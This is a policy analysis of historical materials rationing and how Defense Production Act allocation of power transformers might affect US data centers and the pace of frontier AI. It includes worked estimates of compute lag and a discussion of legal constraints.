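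Meanwhile, the government expanded supply by letting companies write off defense-related plants quickly for tax purposes. Between 1950 and 1954, steelmaking capacity grew by about a quarter and aluminum production roughly doubled. The plan's worst setback was a steel strike of more than seven weeks in the summer of 1952, because allotments couldn't make up for lost production. With supply catching up and the fighting close to an end, the Eisenhower administration ended the plan in mid-1953. It kept a smaller system for military orders, and today's rating rules descend from that system.

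### Oil, 1973–74

Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States in October 1973 because it was supplying Israel during a war. The federal government already controlled oil prices, so they couldn't rise enough to reduce demand. In November Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which was separate from the Defense Production Act, and by January federal officials were telling companies how to divide fuel among their customers. Farmers, the armed forces and emergency services got most or all of what they needed. Most other buyers received a share of what they had bought in the same month of 1972, and states kept a small reserve for hardship cases.

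A rule based on past purchases treats buyers alike only if their needs haven't changed. Suppose two towns each bought 100 truckloads of gasoline in a month of 1972. One has grown and now needs 120, and the other now needs 90. If suppliers give each town 90, the first is 25 percent short and the second has all it needs. If they divide the same 180 truckloads in proportion to current need, both towns are about 14 percent short.

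Economists who studied the episode mostly concluded that the controls made the shortage worse. Drivers in growing suburbs and cities waited in long lines while some rural and vacation areas had plenty of gasoline. Another rule required refiners with more crude oil than average to sell some of it to competitors at controlled prices, which discouraged them from importing more. Drivers also lost time waiting in line, which did nothing to increase the fuel supply. The embargo made some shortage unavoidable, but total supplies fell by less than a tenth, and the lines in some places were far longer than that drop would suggest.

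Gasoline lines disappeared soon after the Arab oil embargo ended in March 1974. Oil price and allocation controls lasted much longer, partly because small refiners and other businesses benefited from them, and the lines returned in 1979 after the Iranian revolution. President Reagan ended the remaining controls in January 1981.

### California gas, 2001

In January 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric was running out of credit because it was paying far more for wholesale electricity than state regulators let it charge customers. Gas suppliers doubted that it would pay its bills, and some refused to deliver without payment in advance. If suppliers had cut off the gas, millions of customers could have lost heat, and gas-fired power plants could have shut down when the state was already having blackouts.

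On January 19, the day before President Clinton left office, his administration used the Defense Production Act, along with other authority, to order the utility's recent suppliers to keep selling to it on similar terms. President Bush extended the order for two weeks, then let it expire in early February. By then state regulators had allowed the utility to pledge its gas stocks and customers' unpaid gas bills as security, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to continue.

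The utility's problem was poor credit more than scarce gas, and the order did not increase the gas supply. It forced suppliers to risk not being paid. The utility filed for bankruptcy in April, though it eventually paid its creditors. Some senators argued that Congress had not intended the defense law to protect a utility from its creditors.

### Vaccines and Tepezza, 2020–21

During the pandemic, vaccine makers needed sterile filters, large plastic bags for growing cells, and production lines that fill vials under sterile conditions. The government gave their orders priority ratings, which applied to suppliers and contract manufacturers that also served other drug companies. Nicastro reports that the Department of Health and Human Services issued 70 ratings for pandemic needs, including vaccines, ventilators and tests.

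Even a small number of rated orders can take over a specialized production line. Horizon Therapeutics relied on Catalent, a contract manufacturer in Indiana, to fill vials of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten sight in severe cases. In December 2020 Horizon announced that rated vaccine orders had taken its planned Catalent slots. Patients normally receive eight infusions, three weeks apart, and some had to stop partway through treatment. Horizon had almost no Tepezza to sell in the first three months of 2021.

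Supply resumed in April after the Food and Drug Administration approved a way to make more vials in each production slot. Faster vaccination may well have justified the delay, since Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day that winter. But nobody was required to compare the two treatments before issuing the ratings. The harm became public because Horizon announced it, and companies with less prominent products may have lost slots without anyone outside the company noticing.

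### How the cases differed

| Case | What officials controlled | Duration | Supply meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| War ratings, 1940–42 | almost anything the services bought | about two years as the main control | grew quickly, but orders grew faster |
| Controlled Materials Plan, 1943–45 | steel, copper, aluminum | ten quarters | caught up early in the plan |
| Korean War controls, 1950–53 | the same metals, and some buildings | almost three years | grew substantially |
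| Oil allocation, 1973–81 | crude oil and most fuels | seven years | domestic output fell for several years |
| California gas, 2001 | sales to one utility | under three weeks | unchanged |
| Vaccine ratings and Tepezza, 2020–21 | filters, bags, filling lines | about four months for Tepezza | more vials per slot |

Controlling fewer goods generally worked better. The Board struggled when it gave priority ratings to everything and did better when it controlled three metals that went into almost every weapon. Three were enough because an agency short of steel for its ships also had to cut its orders for everything else that went into them. In the oil case, by contrast, officials had to set shares for many fuels, regions and types of buyer.

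Officials also needed to know who had what. Steel mills knew how much they had shipped, so the Board could check allotments against output, but it never had a reliable measure of needs. Oil officials estimated current needs from old sales records, and the estimates were wrong. In 2001 the government needed little more than a list of one utility's suppliers. Vaccine officials could more easily identify the supplies that vaccine makers lacked than the other medicines that would be moved back in line.

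Most Americans accepted shortages during the Second World War as a fair sacrifice, though there were some black markets. They were much less patient in 1974, when independent truckers blocked highways to protest fuel prices and shortages. The government printed billions of gasoline ration coupons but never used them. Public acceptance of rationing seems to depend on a clear emergency and a belief that others are giving something up too. The gas order and the vaccine ratings were weak tests of this because few people lost out.

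The wartime plans also ended because supply grew or military demand fell. Oil allocation had no such natural end, and it created businesses that wanted to keep it.

### What carries over to transformers

Ratings inflation can affect electrical equipment just as it affected materials rationed in the past, because it depends on how many rated orders a factory receives compared with its output, not on what the factory makes. The danger today is probably greatest for energy projects, because since September 2026 three cabinet secretaries can each rate orders for them without having to count the others' ratings first. A limit on the number of rated slots at each plant would prevent this, but officials would have to compare projects with one another.

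Allotments work less well for transformers than for steel. One ton of steel plate is much like another, but a large transformer may need several times the winding and oven time of a small one. If officials gave utilities 60 of a plant's 100 annual slots, the utilities could order 60 of the largest units and leave little time for anyone else. Officials would instead have to allot hours in the winding shop, the ovens and the test hall, and they would need to know each design, so M-293 is a better model than the Controlled Materials Plan. Scheduling a few dozen American transformer plants would also be much easier than scheduling the thousands of component makers the Board dealt with.

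Core steel is the exception, because it is a standard product with a single American maker. Officials could allot that company's output much as the Board allotted steel in 1943, and could tell almost exactly how much there was to allot. But they would control only part of the market, because the United States also imports core steel, cores and finished transformers.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The Controlled Materials Plan ran for ten quarters, or about 130 weeks, roughly the average wait for a large power transformer in 2025. Officials could get results sooner by redirecting transformers already in production, as the government did with the Long Beach generators, but that would take equipment from buyers who had paid deposits and planned around it.

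A rule like the one used for oil would be easy to administer but probably unfair. If every buyer received a share of what it bought in 2019, utilities in shrinking areas could claim transformers they didn't need, while those in northern Virginia would get too few. Data center builders that hardly existed in 2019 would get almost nothing, even if officials didn't intend to exclude them.

Utilities can still share spares and swap underused units, as they did in wartime, although they have less spare capacity to find. Adding fans to transformers, another wartime substitute, gains nothing on the many large units that manufacturers now fit with fans from the start.

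Limits on construction are easier to copy, because an official can refuse a building permit without knowing a factory's schedule. Reassigning a canceled project's equipment is harder. If the manufacturer hasn't started the transformer, the next buyer can move up in the queue. Once the manufacturer has wound the coils, the voltages are fixed, and the transformer suits only a buyer whose lines use the same voltages. The Board could adapt the Midwestern turbine for Long Beach because the manufacturer had barely begun it.

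## How much a limit on power equipment would slow frontier AI

If officials kept electrical transformers from a data center, the site would draw less power and run fewer chips, so it could do less computation for training models and answering users. The developer could make up part of the loss by generating its own power, building abroad, or renting chips already running at another company. At current growth rates, a strict limit on power would leave a leading developer about a year behind after two years, or perhaps seven months behind if it took over other companies' capacity.

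### From a transformer to a trained model

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this is equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. Analysts use the H100, a 2022 chip, as a unit of computation. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt data center holds the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s. The AI chips use about 40 percent of the electricity, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Cooling, networks and the rest of the servers use most of the remainder.

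Each step between ordering a transformer and releasing a model takes time:

- A large power transformer takes almost two and a half years to arrive, on average.
- Construction takes 18 to 24 months once the developer has permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).
- After finishing the roof, workers fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this when it dates sites from satellite images.
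- At the cloud company CoreWeave, delivered chips took about three months to start earning money in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.
- Training, testing and releasing a new model takes several more months, as a rough estimate.

Done one after another, these steps would take almost five years. But the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is less than the average wait for a transformer, so their developers must have ordered early, found a faster supplier or started running on another source of power.

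A late transformer delays a site only if everything else is ready first. Suppose a 100-megawatt hall is finished in March and its transformers arrive in September. A developer of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 would go without about 5 percent of its computing capacity for six months. It would probably train its next model at another site and lose some capacity for experiments or customers, so the model would be delayed by much less than six months.

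A limit on new orders would take a long time to work, because developers have already ordered most of the large equipment for sites opening in the next two years. A limit on deliveries would affect sites within weeks.

### Data centers that are already late

The claim that half of new American data centers are in trouble comes mainly from an April 1, 2026 Bloomberg report that almost half of those planned for the year were likely to be delayed or canceled. Bloomberg cited the shortage of transformers, switchgear and batteries as one big reason. Its data came from the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate, which expected up to 12 gigawatts of capacity to open in the United States in 2026 and found only a third of that under construction.

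Sightline's worldwide figures, published in February in Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026), include at least 16 gigawatts due in 2026 across about 140 large projects. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and since a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, Wang expected 30 to 50 percent of the total to be late. The previous year, 26 percent was delayed. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that Sightline found only nine canceled projects. "Almost half" is therefore near the top of Sightline's range, and it refers mostly to delays rather than cancellations.

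Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, has since attributed the figure to a firm called Currence. Currence's report isn't independent confirmation, because it has the same 777 projects, 190 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts under construction as the original. A count by the investment bank Jefferies may be independent confirmation. The Register reported that Jefferies found that 12 of the 24 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction.

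Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject the claim that half of that capacity is canceled. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites through permits and satellite images, and they argue that Sightline compared construction with the wrong total. They say many of the missing projects had only been announced in press releases, by new developers with no customer, financing or equipment orders, and could never have opened in 2026. They add that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for hyperscalers' own sites in North America and by less than 5 percent for sites that developers build for tenants.

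SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize cheaper ones. But its criticism explains why Sightline could find so little construction while companies kept opening sites. Goldman Sachs's analysts take a middle view. In the past, about 72 percent of data centers due within a year opened on time, but the analysts expected about 60 percent to do so over the following year and 50 percent over two years. They say the most common causes of delay are supply chain problems and labor shortages. After accounting for delays, they still forecast that US capacity would grow about 45 percent a year, from about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 95 at the end of 2027.

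Equipment problems can combine with other causes of delay. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, cooling equipment took longer than planned, and the whole phase took 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry. Core Scientific blamed delays at its site in Denton, Texas, on permits, a redesign, weather and construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

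Other projects failed for reasons that more transformers would not have fixed. OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of their Abilene, Texas, campus because of financing disputes and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts, according to PowerStack, an energy newsletter. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of equipment and skilled labor, as a threat even to projects that big technology companies support.

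Nobody has separated the delays caused by equipment shortages from other delays. The evidence fits a moderate effect, in which shortages delay many sites by months, mostly those of less experienced builders, while the largest companies keep growing quickly.

### Ways around a limit

A developer who can't get a grid connection or a transformer has several alternatives, some much faster than others. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives lead times for engines and turbines. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* predicts that gas turbines and engines will dominate for two to five years, before new nuclear plants and transmission lines can contribute. Epoch AI publishes dates for individual sites, including some abroad.

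| Route | Time | Main obstacle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent or reassign chips already running | weeks | price, other customers' contracts | rough estimate |
| Fuel cells | months | gas supply | rough estimate |
| Batteries | under a year | they store power but don't generate it | rough estimate |
| Refitted jet engines | a year or so | supply of old engines | rough estimate |
| Data center abroad | about 18 months to a first phase | export controls on chips | Epoch AI |
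| Piston engines | 1–3 years | emissions permits | Foley & Lardner |
| Large gas turbines | 2–4 years, and longer for many new orders | manufacturers' queues | Foley & Lardner |
| New nuclear plant or transmission line | 5–10 years | permits and construction | National Center for Energy Analytics |

A data center that generates its own power may not need a large power transformer, the type with the longest queue, because medium-voltage switchgear can often handle a gas turbine's output directly. The site still needs switchgear and distribution transformers, and CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* warns that electrical equipment backlogs still threaten supply despite such workarounds. A limit on large transformers alone would push developers toward on-site power, while a limit that included switchgear would be much harder to avoid.

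Only 3 percent of the sites due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on on-site power, according to Latitude Media. But sites with some on-site power make up almost half of all announced capacity, because the biggest campuses favor it.

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, meant for OpenAI, shows how emissions limits can replace turbine supply as the obstacle to powering a data center. Its developers planned two gas plants, one with 34 turbines, and would choose the models based on what they could buy. One option was the TM2500, a trailer-mounted version of the engine that drives American destroyers. State regulators found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the limit its developers had requested. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons a year.

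The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site's first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Fuel cells can be deployed very quickly elsewhere. Bloom Energy, which makes them, said in 2025 that it could power a data center for Oracle within 90 days.

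Batteries help mainly when a utility has enough power for most of the year but not on the hottest afternoons. The utility can connect a data center early if the owner promises to stop drawing from the grid during those hours. Running a 100-megawatt data center for four hours takes 400 megawatt-hours of batteries. Most of the world's batteries come from China, so the August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment could restrict the supply of batteries too.

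Developers can also pay to skip the queue. Some companies sell or lease land that already has a grid connection, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in an existing warehouse. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, hyperscalers have also quietly bought Chinese equipment, and xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. The August order also threatens access to Chinese equipment.

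Building abroad takes longer but can add a great deal of capacity. Epoch AI shows an OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates growing from nothing in June 2025 to the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2026. It is due to reach 2 million by the start of 2028, which would exceed OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Data centers abroad often buy transformers from the same Korean and Japanese factories as American ones, so a limit on American deliveries could free production slots for foreign sites. Washington could still close this route by blocking exports of the chips.

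Taking over existing chips is the fastest way around a limit. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could take over capacity from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to neither serving users nor its training runs. A company could shift some of that computation to a large training run within weeks, though it would give up other research. Spreading a training run across several sites could also help. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers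 apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

### A worked example

To estimate the effect on AI progress, compare one developer with and without a limit, using these assumptions:

- Without the limit, its power capacity grows 50 percent a year.
- With the limit, its capacity grows 10 percent a year.
- Better chips give 40 percent more computation per watt each year.
- Better methods triple what a given amount of computation achieves each year.

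After two years, the developer has 2.25 times its original power without the limit and 1.21 times with it. Better chips and methods help equally in both cases, so with the limit the developer has 54 percent (1.21/2.25) of the computation it would otherwise have had.

The capped developer's effective computation still multiplies by 4.62 each year (1.1 from power × 1.4 from chips × 3 from methods). To reach the level it would have had without the limit, it needs 1.86 times its current effective computation (2.25/1.21), which takes about five months at that rate.

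More generally, let u be yearly power growth without the limit, c growth with it, h the gain from chips and m the gain from methods, all as multiples. After T years,

lag = T × ln(u/c) / ln(c × h × m).

The 50 percent figure is close to Goldman Sachs's forecast for all US data centers, but leading developers are growing much faster. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after. The company expects a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will multiply by about 2.5 each year until then.

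The 40 percent figure for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Newer data are consistent with it. The record for computation at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies about 43 percent more computation per watt each year.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary most. S&P Global cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year*, a secondhand summary of two 2025 studies, gives central estimates from 3 to about 10 times a year.

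The table replaces the 50 percent with 2.5 times, then changes one input at a time from that new baseline.

| Case after two years | Share of the computation without a limit | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 54% | 5 months |
| **New baseline: power grows 2.5 times a year without a limit** | **19%** | **13 months** |
| Power would have tripled each year | 13% | 16 months |
| Limit allows no growth | 16% | 15 months |
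| Limit allows 50% growth | 36% | 7 months |
| Chips improve 30% a year | 19% | 14 months |
| Chips improve 60% a year | 19% | 12 months |
| Methods improve 8 times a year | 19% | 8 months |
| Methods improve 10 times a year | 19% | 7 months |
| Limit slows methods from 3 times a year to 2 | 19% | 26 months |

Of the four original inputs, the one that matters most is how much the developer's power would have grown without a limit. Correcting that growth from 50 percent to 2.5 times adds eight months to the estimated delay. Chip efficiency hardly matters, because the developer gets better chips with or without a limit.

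The largest change in the table comes from dropping the other cases' assumption that methods improve equally fast with and without the limit. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need computation. If the limit slowed improvement from threefold a year to twofold, the lag would double to more than two years. Scarcity could also push researchers to look harder for savings, so the true effect may lie between the two cases.

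The example also assumes that the whole fleet becomes more efficient every year. That is nearly true today because fleets grow so fast that most chips are new. Under a limit on power equipment, the developer would get the full gain only by replacing its old chips. If it put new chips only in its few new halls, its computation would grow by about 36 percent over two years instead of 137 percent. At the earlier figure of $3 billion of chips per 100 megawatts, refitting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts with new chips would cost $57 billion, a little more than the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on computation in 2026.

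The lag also depends on whether the developer can get around the limit by renting or buying capacity that is already running. If the developer in the new baseline doubled its share of the total this way over the two years, it would have 39 percent of the computation it would have had without a limit, and the lag would fall from 13 months to about seven. It could do this only while others were willing to rent or sell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computation grew 2.6 times, so the limit may affect serving customers less than training.

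In the new baseline, each additional year of the limit adds more than six months to the lag. The formula probably overestimates the lag over longer periods, because the leading developers can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once they are using most of the world's AI computing power, quadrupling their share of it in absolute terms each year would require spending on chips and data centers to more than double annually. If their growth would slow even without a limit, a limit would reduce it by less.

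The same method can estimate how much faster AI would progress if priority ratings ended every delay. Goldman Sachs forecast that 11.5 gigawatts would open in the last nine months of 2026, which it treated as about 60 percent of what developers had scheduled. If everything scheduled had opened on time, US capacity at the end of the year would have been about 13 percent higher. For a developer whose power grows 2.5 times a year, 13 percent more computation is worth about three weeks of progress. This estimate is probably too high, because ratings can't resolve permit delays or local opposition, and some of the scheduled projects existed only as plans.

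### Why smaller developers would lose most

Small developers have trouble holding a place in the queue for power equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now normally prepay 10 to 15 percent to secure a slot. At $2,500 per kilowatt, a 100-megawatt plant costs $250 million and requires a deposit of $25 million to $38 million, often before the buyer has permits. A hyperscaler can spread that risk over several sites, but a startup may have to put all its money into one.

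Most small developers rent their chips, so a limit would affect them through rental prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. At that higher price, a startup with a fixed budget gets about 23 percent fewer hours. A limit on new data centers would raise prices further, and cloud companies could keep more chips for themselves. Google says about half of its AI computation goes to its cloud business, which includes many outside customers.

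The design of a limit could widen the gap between large and small developers. If officials let every company grow 10 percent a year from its current size, a developer with 1.9 gigawatts could add 190 megawatts in the first year, one with 20 megawatts could add 2, and a company founded after the rule took effect could add none.

Small developers also have some advantages. A 20-megawatt site can often use a smaller transformer, which arrives sooner, or fit into an existing building. Many small companies adapt open models, which takes far less computation than training their own. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer's own chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A limit would therefore probably hurt midsize developers most, because they need hundreds of megawatts to train a competitive model but can't outbid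 the leaders for that power.

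## Whether governments could and would ration power equipment for AI

The US government could probably ration large transformers to protect the electric grid, which would slow frontier AI as a side effect. Its legal case would be much weaker if it rationed them to slow AI. Neither kind of rationing looks likely soon. The Trump administration wants more data centers, and in June 2026 it showed that it can take an AI model off the market without restricting anyone's power equipment.

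### The two findings in section 101(b)

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act lets the president ration materials, and section 101(b) limits that power. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, forbids control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense; and
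- the national defense can't get the amount it needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Large power transformers easily meet the scarcity test, since the act's definition of materials includes manufactured goods and buyers wait years for delivery. As Roll Call notes, Trump's April 2026 determination on grid equipment already names transformers as essential to the national defense. He made it to spend money under section 303, so rationing would need a new finding, but officials could reuse much of the reasoning. Standard switchgear would be harder to call scarce because some factories deliver it in about six months.

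The hardship test depends on whose orders count as national defense. Congress gave the test roughly its present form in 1953, when it ended most controls on the civilian market but kept an exception for cases where defense orders were so large that civilians would otherwise run badly short. Military buyers today need far too few transformers to cause such a shortage. At the plant in the earlier example, which makes 100 transformers a year and has 250 on order, building two rated military transformers every year would lengthen everyone else's wait by only 19 days.

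The result changes if officials use the act's own definition of national defense, which includes energy production. Suppose new power plants and transmission lines count as defense and need 60 of the factory's 100 transformers each year. If officials rated all 60 orders, everyone else would share the remaining 40, and their wait would grow from 2.5 years to more than six. Officials could then argue that rationing the factory's whole output would do less harm.

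Recent presidents haven't had to prove these findings in detail. In March 2020 Trump declared in a single sentence that the medical supplies needed against Covid met the criteria of section 101(b), and he let the health secretary add others to the list. In 2022 Biden authorized similar control over the ingredients of infant formula. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting some masks and gloves without permission, contrary to the claim by the Conference Board, a business research group, that nobody has invoked it since the Cold War. Rationing power equipment among American buyers would go much further than that export restriction.

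The Commerce Department's rules add some paperwork, which a determined administration could complete in a few days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market* (2014), the secretary submits written findings to the president through his national security and homeland security advisers.

Officials might not need section 101(b) if they rationed equipment for energy projects under section 101(c). That section opens with "notwithstanding," and it sets conditions for controlling the distribution of supplies "in the marketplace," so Congress evidently expected officials to use it for that purpose. Under a 1975 energy law, the president keeps the power in section 101(c) even if the Defense Production Act expires, unless Congress expressly says otherwise. Energy ratings may therefore survive a lapse on December 11, at least in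 the form that Congress approved in 1975. The same law protects the power from later amendments, so H.R. 7688 might have to state expressly that it narrows section 101(c).

### Whether slowing AI counts as national defense

If officials openly withheld transformers from data centers to slow AI, they could argue that the Defense Production Act covers the protection of critical infrastructure, and that AI systems able to break into power grids or water utilities endanger such infrastructure. The act's purposes have already expanded considerably. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, links this to a rethinking of national security at the end of the Cold War, and Biden used the act to support heat pump manufacturing.

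But the hardship test concerns how much of a material the national defense needs, and slowing AI doesn't require any transformers. If slowing AI were the only aim, the president couldn't truthfully find that the national defense was short of them. Section 101(c) wouldn't help either, because officials can use it only to maximize domestic energy supplies. Slowing AI also fits poorly with the law's general purpose, which *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes as shaping American industry so that it can provide essential goods when the country calls on it.

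An official who wanted both a stronger grid and slower AI would therefore give the grid as the reason. The order could look the same whichever goal motivated it. It might reserve 60 of a plant's 100 transformers for utilities and power plants and leave data center builders to compete with everyone else for the rest.

### What courts might do

Courts have sometimes stopped presidents from exceeding their economic powers. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that no law allowed the seizure. In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let the president impose tariffs.

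A hyperscaler that lost its transformers would cite both cases, but the government's position would be stronger here. Section 101 expressly lets the president "allocate" materials and leaves the manner and extent to him. The government could also point out that in 1980 Congress barred presidents from using the act to ration gasoline among classes of consumers without congressional approval, but has never done the same for electrical equipment.

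Judges might look harder at the motive. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason seemed contrived. If officials said they were rationing transformers to protect the grid while their emails described a plan to slow AI, a developer could make the same argument. Courts examine a president's national security findings less closely. In 2018 the Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite his campaign statements about Muslims. A finding by the president would therefore be safer in court than one by a cabinet secretary.

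Officials would also have to step in before a developer owned the transformer, because the act's power to requisition property has lapsed and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The developer probably wouldn't be compensated for a lost production slot.

### Prices, resale and tracking

Rationing would create a strong temptation to resell. The government could decide who got transformers but couldn't set their price without a joint resolution of Congress, which the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* requires for wage and price controls. A utility with a reserved slot might buy two 100 MVA transformers for $7 million, while getting the pair six months sooner would be worth at least $40 million to the builder of a 100-megawatt data center.

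The ban on hoarding would stop only some of these deals. Once the president designates a good as scarce, nobody may accumulate more than they reasonably need, or buy it to resell above the prevailing market price. If rationing drives up the market price, a utility could resell at the higher price without breaking the resale rule. It could also keep the transformers and install them at a substation that serves the data center. Officials would need to control where the equipment went as well as who bought it.

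The act also requires officials who allocate a material to give small businesses a fair share, where practicable, based on what they normally receive. According to the U.S. Code's *Small business*, emerging firms should get special consideration. This might help AI startups more than small utilities, many of which are cooperatives or city departments that may not count as businesses because they don't operate for profit.

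Officials could probably keep track of large transformers. If US data center capacity grew by 25 gigawatts a year, about the rate Goldman Sachs forecasts, and every 100 megawatts needed two of them, builders would install about 500 a year. Customs records would cover the imports, a few dozen American plants could report the rest, and the finished substations are visible in satellite images.

Smaller equipment would be much harder to track. Supplying the same 25 gigawatts would take at least 10,000 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA each, the size a large commercial building might use. The country has more than 70 million distribution transformers in service, and a developer could buy the ones it needed through contractors, landlords or subsidiaries without attracting attention. Rationing only large transformers would be feasible, but developers could avoid it by generating power on site.

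### Limits on grid connections

A utility or regulator can refuse to connect a data center without knowing which factory made its transformers. Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands have all used this approach, mainly because their grids were full or land was scarce.

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator told grid companies to consider a data center applicant's location and its ability to cut demand and supply its own power. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that it wouldn't connect new data centers around Dublin until 2028. Some developers applied for gas connections to generate their own electricity. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions, including a requirement that new data centers provide generation or storage to match their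 demand.

Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to early 2022, when data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity. It then held a competition and in 2023 gave about 80 megawatts of capacity to four winners, chosen partly for their energy efficiency. Much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, in Malaysia, which quickly became one of Southeast Asia's largest data center markets. The pause did much more to protect Singapore's grid than to limit computing in the region.

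The Netherlands temporarily stopped most new hyperscale data centers in 2022, after a public fight over a campus that Meta planned near Zeewolde. It later banned sites of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts outside two northern areas. In 2024 the Dutch regulator let grid operators in congested areas give some customers priority. Projects that relieve congestion come first, followed by safety services such as hospitals and the police, and then basic needs such as housing and schools. Ordinary data centers get no priority. This is perhaps the closest modern example of a government ranking electricity customers by social need, although it rations grid connections rather than equipment.

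In the United States, states and utilities make most of these decisions. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in a grid emergency. Developers can avoid a strict state by building in another, much as they left Singapore for Johor, but moving takes time, and the best sites already have power nearby.

Federal officials can also act when the grid is short of power. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that lets a power distributor switch large customers to their backup supplies if necessary. An order like this can affect a running data center within hours, but it lasts only as long as the emergency. An AI developer loses some computing time but can still grow.

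| Lever | Who decides | When a data center is affected | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing transformers on order | the president, or possibly one secretary | months to years | on-site generation |
| Refusing a grid connection | utilities and state regulators | before construction, usually | another state or on-site generation |
| Ordering a switch to backup power | federal officials and the local utility | within hours | a larger backup supply |

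### Rating data center equipment as defense work

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed giving AI priority. Its 2024 annual report called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work. It also recommended that the Defense Secretary give a DX rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem," a phrase broad enough to cover a data center's transformers.

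Supporters can argue that a hyperscaler bids only what a transformer is worth to the company, which leaves out the benefit to the country of having better cyber defenses or military planning tools a few months before a rival does. Priority ratings cost taxpayers almost nothing, and the government has used them to speed up weapons production for decades. If frontier AI is as important as a missile program, it seems odd to give a missile factory priority for switchgear but not an AI developer.

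Even if priority ratings ended every data center delay, leading developers would gain only about three weeks. The actual gain would be smaller, because ratings can't speed up imported transformers, and permits or financing cause many of the delays. DX ratings would also put commercial data centers ahead of the Navy's destroyers, whose orders generally carry the lower DO rating. If GE Aerospace could build 40 LM2500 engines a year, which power the destroyers, and a developer placed DX orders for all 40, the Navy would get none that year.

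Priority makes more sense for a few data centers that do military work. Officials would first need a contract that ties the site to defense. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can't use funds from the stopgap law, which runs to December 11, to start new production. That could delay a new program, but not an existing one.

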